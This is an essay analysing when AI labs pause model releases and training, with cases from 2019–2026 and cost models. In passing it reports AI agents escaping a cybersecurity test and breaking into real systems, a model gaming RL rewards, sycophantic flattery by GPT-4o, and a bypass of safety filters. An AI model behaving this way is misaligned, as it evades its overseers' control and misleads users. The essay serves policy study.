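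Customers without access to Mythos Preview could buy Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing the restricted model. Quartz (2026) described Opus 4.7 as the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic said Opus 4.7 was less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and that the company would test new safeguards against hacking on less capable models first. Opus 4.7 came with filters that detect and block dangerous requests, and Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to limit the model's hacking skills. The company planned to use what it learned from these filters to work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

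Opus 4.7 therefore gave Anthropic experience with its filters as well as revenue. A lab learns how well its filters work when large numbers of people use a model and try to get around the filters, and a withheld model gets no such use. A substitute that provides this experience can shorten the halt, so it can reduce L, the loss from halting, as well as adding to R, the part of that loss that the substitute recovers. Anthropic also weakened Opus 4.7's hacking ability, which made it less likely that the same danger would stop both models.

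Prices give a rough idea of how much revenue Opus could recover. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). When Anthropic put a model of the Mythos class on general sale in June, it charged twice as much as for Opus, according to Tech Brew. If customers who stayed processed the same amount of text with Opus as they would have with the new model, Opus recovered about half of the revenue from each of them. The lost profit was probably smaller than the lost revenue, because a more capable model usually takes more computing power to run.

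Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the quarter in which it withheld Mythos. Nobody outside the company knows how much Mythos would have added, but with sales growing that fast, Anthropic could withhold it and still pay its bills.

The halt lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" in the announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Mythos Preview never went on general sale.

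Safety may not have been the only reason for the halt. Glasswing's partners paid $25 and $125 per million tokens, five times the price of Opus, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. Labs were short of computing power at the time, so Anthropic may have been unable to serve it to millions of people in April. Fable 5 cost 60 percent less in June, which fits this explanation, though it was a different model.

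The announcement was also good publicity, and ITPro cautioned readers against taking everything Anthropic said about Mythos at face value. This halt evidently did not frighten investors away, though labs may fear that halts will. In late May, with the model still off the market, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Quartz, 2026).

Outsiders also took the halt seriously, even though Opus made it fairly cheap for Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits the Mythos disclosure with jolting the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Officials were presumably responding to the flaws the model had found, not to the revenue Anthropic was giving up. A cheap halt can therefore still work as a warning if the lab publishes convincing evidence with it.

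### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, work that would speed up frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. Opus 4.8 answers the questions the filters block.

This arrangement reduces the cost of holding back a dangerous ability, because the lab needs a substitute only for the uses it blocks. Suppose a customer would spend $1 million on Fable without filters, and 5 percent of this work goes to Opus at half the price. Anthropic loses $25,000. If it withheld Fable completely and the customer used Opus for everything, it would lose $500,000.

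The filters also block some harmless work, and a programmer whose requests keep going to the weaker model may look for another supplier. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, said at the launch that Fable might block some benign requests at first, according to Fortune (2026).

The split protects the public only if people cannot get around the filters. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Fable 5, which performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters kept passing the work to that model. Anyone who defeated the filters could in principle use the extra ability.

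Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement for later versions, and the restricted model has become much cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic also earns money from the dangerous version, by selling it only to customers it chooses.

### Halts that came from the government

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

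Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same material on other models, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce that demonstration. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor.

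Anthropic ended the dispute with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company also accepted conditions requiring it to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, but other partners had to wait longer.

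In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the administration's request. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's own framework did not call for the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that the most powerful version, Sol, had stayed below the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked.

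OpenAI complied, though it said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. Government scientists tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

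Before the government intervened, both companies had older models to sell but still released the new ones. Opus 4.8 would have made up for just as much of the loss if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable voluntarily. The older models made it easier to comply, but the companies halted because the government made the consequences of continuing much worse.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It thought the reported bypass exposed no capability that weaker models lacked, so it saw little harm to prevent. If a lab's managers think a new model is safe, they have no reason to use a substitute, even an excellent one.

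### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models is separate from the six-week training delay it announced the same day, although some news reports treated them as one. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei said the company had postponed some launches because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

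This reasoning resembles an if-then commitment, but Anthropic decides what standard its filters must meet and when they have met it. Amodei presented the pause as an example of the company voluntarily accepting a costly delay, not as something its Responsible Scaling Policy required.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A lab that limits internal use gives up some of the research advantage that Anthropic kept when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public but let its staff use it.

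Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, is an unusually strong substitute. In Anthropic's published comparison, it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on almost every test. Customers who want the best public model have little reason to leave while Anthropic improves its filters. The pause will become more expensive if a rival releases something better, and Anthropic's decision about whether to continue it then would be better evidence of its resolve than the first few weeks have been.

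Anthropic had other reasons to want to look careful. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had just published a statement that the company was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

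At the valuation investors expected before the listing, a 7 percent rise would be worth more than $120 billion. If investors reward a lab for halting, the lab can lose little or even gain. One morning's trading is weak evidence of this, though, because Amodei had announced several things at once and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

Amodei cites Anthropic's record of giving up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. The 2026 cases fit that description, since Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview but withdrew Fable 5 under orders.

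### OpenAI's withdrawal and delay in 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of an old version replacing a new one. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the model, which was then the default in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged them even when their ideas were bad, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and restored the previous version. The company's safety framework had no threshold for flattery, so no written trigger applied.

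The old version was a close to perfect substitute. OpenAI had been running it a few days earlier, users knew it, and many preferred it. The company probably lost nothing by going back, and it had a strong commercial reason to do so because people were mocking the update online.

However, the same substitute, the old version, had been available before the launch, and OpenAI could have kept it running at almost no cost. Some of the company's expert testers had warned that the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it had done well in the company's measurements and in trials with users. Between 25 and 28 April, the evidence of a problem and the public anger grew, while the alternative stayed the same. An easy way back helps a lab reverse a mistake quickly, but it may also make managers more relaxed about taking the risk.

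OpenAI also delayed an open-weight model that summer. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so the developer cannot withdraw it if a danger appears later. Sam Altman announced a first delay in June for reasons of quality, saying the research team had found something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July he announced a second delay for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later, after deliberately training versions for misuse and concluding that even these did not reach its "high" threshold for dangerous capabilities.

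This halt cost OpenAI very little, because the model was going to be free and ChatGPT subscriptions kept bringing in money. The delay may have protected revenue, since some customers might have dropped OpenAI's paid models for the free one. OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its model for competitive reasons, because Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open model in the same week as the second delay.

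### Cases that count against the idea

Two early halts came from labs that had no other products to sell. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He said the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race, and that the decision probably had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic had no other product to replace the lost sales, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not yet exist. By the time it released Claude in March 2023,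 ChatGPT had already started the race, so there was less reason to wait.

A lab can evidently halt without a substitute. But neither company had customers or product sales to lose, and OpenAI was still a nonprofit in early 2019. In 2022 nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be. Anthropic may have given up billions of dollars, but its decision depended on what its leaders expected to lose, which was probably much less. The condition L − qR ≤ P can hold without a substitute if L looks small enough.

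That explanation fits the facts, but so does a simpler one, that the founders cared enough about the danger to accept a large loss. The account of the 2022 delay comes from Amodei, who gave it when it helped to show that Anthropic was responsible. Without records of what its leaders expected at the time, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

Google is a different kind of counterexample, because it has far more other business than OpenAI or Anthropic. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Critics complained that the documentation was late and thin. Google could have kept selling its older Gemini models while it finished the documents, and its income from search advertising would have covered the cost of almost any delay.

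Google's advertising business is an independent project, however, because it earns the same whether or not Google holds back a model. The older Gemini models were real substitutes, but they could not show that Google had caught up with OpenAI, which was what Google was competing to do. Thin documentation does not prove that Google ignored a danger. The case is a reason not to expect caution from a company merely because it is large and has many products, but it is not an example of a broken promise to halt.

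### What the known cases leave out

The table lists the eight halts in order. Under "Who required it", "Nobody" means that the lab acted at its own discretion.

| Model | Danger cited | Who required it | What else the lab could sell | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news and spam | Nobody | Nothing | 9 months | Little sign of misuse |
| First Claude, 2022 | Uncertain safety, starting a race | Nobody | Nothing | About 6 months | Probably ChatGPT's launch |
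| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery | Nobody | Previous version | Permanent | OpenAI abandoned the update |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Misuse of weights it could not recall | Nobody | ChatGPT and paid models | Under 4 weeks | Further tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking | Nobody | Opus models | 9 weeks | New safeguards on a newer model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | US government | Opus models | 19 days for Fable | New filter and agreed conditions |
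| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Security risks | US government, by request | Older GPT models | About 2 weeks | Government tests |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Weak filters against misuse | Nobody | Fable 5.2 | Still in force in early December | Not over |

In six of the eight cases the lab had something else to sell, but this does not show that substitutes lead to halts. Every leading lab has had older models on sale since 2023, including when it released new ones without delay. Measuring the effect would require knowing what share of releases labs halted with and without substitutes. Suppose labs with substitutes had considered 100 releases and halted 6, while labs without them had considered 10 and halted 2. The halt rate would be 6 percent with substitutes and 20 percent without, even though most of the halts came from labs with substitutes.

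Labs also do not announce every halt. A company can shelve a model the public has never heard of, or postpone a launch it never gave a date for. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had delayed some launches and limited a model's internal use only because Amodei mentioned it afterwards. Labs have more reason to disclose a halt when it makes them look responsible or when customers would notice it anyway. The known cases therefore probably over-represent halts that did little harm to a lab's business or helped its reputation.

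Decisions not to halt are even harder to find. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic released the model later that month. It may have had good answers to the warning, but this is the kind of decision a substitute project might have affected, and the public knows of it through a magazine profile. If a lab's assessors decide that a borderline result does not count as a trigger, there may be no public sign that they considered a halt.

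Outsiders working inside the labs could eventually fill some of these gaps. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If such evaluators could also see release decisions and publish how often a lab considered a halt and what it decided, researchers could compare the missing cases with the eight in the table.

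## Training pauses during which other research continued

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, its own researchers went on using it. A training halt affects research more directly, but a lab that stops one large run can still train smaller models, test new methods and have its existing models write code. With this other work available, the lab loses less by halting and is more likely to go through with it. The same work can also bring the lab closer to the capability that the halt was supposed to delay.

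The invented lab would lose $4 billion by halting or $2 billion by breaking its promise. If it halts a training run for six weeks, it is sure to recover $1.5 billion by selling its older model, but it still has to decide what to do with the idle chips and staff. The table gives invented figures for three choices, with money in billions of dollars.

| Use of the idle chips and staff | Amount this recovers | Cost of halting | Delay to the dangerous capability |
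|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 0.2 | 4 − 1.7 = 2.3 | 42 days |
| A phone model | 1.0 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 40 days |
| Research on building better large models | 2.0 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 3 days |

If the lab could do only safety work during a halt, halting would cost it more than breaking the promise, so it would continue the run. If it can choose freely, it picks the research on large models, and the halt delays the dangerous capability by only three days. The public would be much better off if the lab put three-eighths of the idle resources into the phone model and the rest into safety. The lab would then recover another 0.5, halting would cost exactly 2, and the dangerous capability would arrive nearly six weeks late. But the lab has no financial reason to choose this mixture unless its promise limits what it may do during a halt.

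### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

On 19 July 2026 a security alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test, and staff began stopping the test runs. A day later they connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then checked each remaining job before letting it resume.

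OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In RL, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI said it was using them to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards before going ahead. It mentioned no pause in pretraining, and customers could use its products throughout.

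A written commitment explains only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the "critical" threshold. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. But Axios reported that Sam Altman had already said in July that the break-in forced the company to pause model training. The earliest stoppages therefore cannot have been a response to the finding about Astra, although OpenAI later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

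Some of Astra's training and testing also continued after the finding because it met OpenAI's strictest security requirements. Many other jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted each company's past promise to stop and told them to "pause AI development". Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was glad that OpenAI had locked down Astra but noted that it had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release the model soon. The OpenAI promise that Sanders quoted was to "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. This could mean halting all development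 or only work on the dangerous model, and a lab with other models in progress will naturally prefer the narrower reading.

### Anthropic's pauses before and after its own incidents

Anthropic had been slowing parts of its work since the spring, but described most of this publicly only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during reinforcement learning. They went back to a version of the model that hadn't yet learned to do this and repeated three days of training.

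In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for about a month. It had been making environments faster than it could check them, and models were finding ways to cheat in some of them. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use and returned those to use only after fixing them.

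This repair work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. An environment that rewards cheating can teach a model dangerous habits, and it fails to teach the skill it was built for. Anthropic probably made its models both safer and more capable by fixing such environments.

Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or RL for safety and security work. Product teams stopped developing most new features, though the company kept selling its existing products. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

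After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real computer systems. It stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than the company's own account. By the end of August most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending checks or better monitoring.

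Two weeks earlier, when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A pause of several weeks after the July incidents would probably have been under way by then, or only just over. Anthropic may have thought that stopping some environments was too minor to count as a pause. Still, the episode shows that outsiders can learn little from a lab's statement that it has not needed to halt.

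Anthropic said in a statement to Axios for *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it had paused training to give itself time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed systems in which models run. It used the time to do this, building a monitor that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. It put a modified version of the monitor into the RL environments before restarting them.

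In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension was narrower than the summer pauses because it applied to tests, not training, and evaluators could still run any test that worked in a sealed sandbox. No halt clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy covered incidents like these, so all of Anthropic's pauses from April to October were discretionary.

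### The November delay

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because it applied to pretraining and, according to Amodei, did not follow an incident. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had decided its next generation of models required a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it postponed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. As with its pause on releases, Anthropic sets this standard itself and judges when it has met it. Outsiders could not have predicted the halt from a published rule, and they cannot check in January whether it should end.

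The delay applies only to this model's pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes, so smaller-scale research continues. Rojas reports that the more than 100 employees moving to safety and security come from the pretraining, RL and inference teams. The transfer should therefore slow some of the work that the delay doesn't cover.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that this might not be a real pause, because Anthropic could have just finished pretraining some models and now need its chips for post-training (the later stages that include RL). It would then have had little use for a new pretraining run until January anyway. Another commenter replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. That would be a reasonable check on an outright lie,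 but a lab could honestly delay one run and still use the chips to make an existing model more capable. Outsiders would need to know how Anthropic used its computing power in those six weeks to settle the question.

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7 percent higher and closed up 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though the delay was not the only news.

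Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and finds the wait hopelessly short. During the wait, Anthropic can use the new model for safety research and its older models for anything. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

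### The estimate of two to three days

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of these measures' effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's modelling, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

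The group's forecasts estimate how much effective compute a lab needs to reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to place this milestone by starting with how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and work out how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling it is 1, so the engineers are twice as fast, and after another it is 2, so they are three times as fast.

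A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after reading this, all its forecasters expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Their estimate of the delay therefore applies to a world in which AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI.

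A simpler calculation shows how a six-week training pause can delay research by only a few days. Suppose a lab's next model will make its research 6 percent faster, and the lab gets that model 42 days late. Working at its old speed during those 42 days, the lab falls behind by 6 percent of 42 days, or about 2.5 days of work at that speed. With the new model, that work takes 2.4 days, so the pause delays the lab's research by 2.4 days. Any improvement between 5 and 8 percent gives a delay of 2 to 3 days. If the new model would have made research 50 percent faster, the delay would be 14 days.

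This is much cruder than the AI Futures model, and it assumes that the delayed model matters only as a research tool. If the delayed model is itself dangerous, for example because it would be the first that could guide a novice through making a certain weapon, holding it back for six weeks may postpone that danger by nearly six weeks. The delay would be shorter if the lab used more RL to give an existing model the same skill sooner.

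### How much of the gap comes from continuing research

The six-week (42-day) delay is 39 to 40 days longer than its estimated effect. If Anthropic stopped all training and research for six weeks and then resumed where it left off, it would reach its own next milestones about six weeks late. In the simple calculation, continuing research therefore explains the entire difference.

In reality, new chips also arrive during the delay, so the January run can be larger or finish sooner than one that began in November. Rivals keep working too. If one of them would reach a dangerous capability first, even a complete stop at Anthropic would barely change when the world faces it. Continuing research can account for at most 39 to 40 days of the gap, and probably accounts for most of it, since Lifland describes the scenario as a delay "while not stopping R&D". Finding the exact share would take a second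 run of the AI Futures model in which Anthropic's research also stopped.

Estimates of how long a waiting period would delay AI progress support this explanation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI would advance once it was automating research. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They write that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

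| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts 6 weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

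The two-week wait slows progress more than the six-week delay because the delay happens once, whereas the wait would apply to each new model, including later ones that contribute far more to research. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if all capabilities research stopped each time. The estimates in the table are smaller, as expected if the lab keeps working with the previous model. They also assume that Anthropic keeps up the wait for as long as AI progress is accelerating, which is a strong assumption because the wait is an experiment.

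### What six weeks can buy

Amodei could reply that the delay's main purpose was to allow time for security and alignment work, and that it can succeed even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. This argument is most convincing for security. Suppose a training run lasts 13 weeks, and hackers have a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights in any week under the old security and a 0.2 percent chance under the new. The new security takes six weeks to install. If the lab starts training immediately, the total risk of theft is about 7 percent. If it waits for the new security, the risk is about 2.6 percent. The actual benefit is somewhat smaller, because weights stolen early in a run are worth less, but it does not depend on slowing research.

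A few weeks can also be useful for some alignment work. Anthropic took about a month to find and fix many of its faulty RL environments, and several weeks to build a monitor for the riskier ones. It makes sense to finish such repairs before a run starts, because a model that has learned to cheat may need retraining. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses as "a good first step" but told Nolan that companies still had to use the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls.

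Other alignment work would take far longer. Drake Thomas of Anthropic listed several things that slower AI development would make possible, including much better methods for understanding what happens inside models, a strong system of independent auditors and a more developed science of how AI behaviour arises. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. On that view, six weeks may be enough to fix a known fault but not to learn how to align a much more capable system.

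If capabilities research continues at nearly full speed, moving staff to safety work may also do more good than delaying the run. Suppose a lab needs 20 weeks to finish a safeguard, and the capability that calls for it is 18 weeks away. A three-day delay would not close that gap, but moving enough engineers to the safety team to finish in 17 weeks would. The transfer also takes those engineers off capabilities research. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people may therefore matter more than the change of date, which got most of the attention.

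Lifland also sees some value in practising delays. A lab that has tried a 14-day wait will know which teams it disrupts and how to enforce it, and could impose a longer one more easily in an emergency. The training delay has the same benefit, provided that Anthropic learns from it how to stop work it would rather continue.

### Promises about what may continue

In its promise to halt, a lab could sort its other work by what that work advances. Safety work directly addresses the reason for the halt but brings in little money. An unrelated product, such as a phone model or a weather model, can recover some of the loss without bringing the danger much closer. Research into training larger models recovers the most for a lab whose investors are paying for future progress, but it can undo most of the delay from the halt.

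Projects are often hard to classify. OpenAI meant its smaller training runs in August to test its safeguards, but its researchers presumably also learned from them how to train a larger model well. If a lab uses its idle chips to speed up a coding assistant, its own programmers may benefit as much as its customers. A lab that wants to keep its researchers busy can truthfully describe a good deal of capabilities work as safety work.

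Partly for this reason, some proposals restrict the use of new models instead of their training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a lab register a short digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the lab could use that version only for safety testing, but it could continue to train the model. annawang prefers this to delaying training, which would create an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that could cause the sudden jump Alaga and Schuett warned about.

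The overhang is a serious drawback of Anthropic's November delay if the company spends the six weeks improving its training methods, but a smaller one if it spends them mainly on security. But a restriction on use also leaves a gap, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, as Gould and Bostock's estimates show.

Lifland favours a cap on the computing power a lab may use for AI research. This would close both routes, since neither an old model nor a new method is much help to researchers who lack the chips to test their ideas. An auditor could probably also check how many chips a lab was using more easily than judge the purpose of each experiment. The cap would make halting more expensive, though, because the invented lab could no longer reduce its cost to $0.5 billion by using its idle chips for research on larger models. With the phone model, halting would cost the lab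 $1.5 billion, and it would still halt. If it had no such product and could only do safety work, halting would cost $2.3 billion, and it would break its promise.
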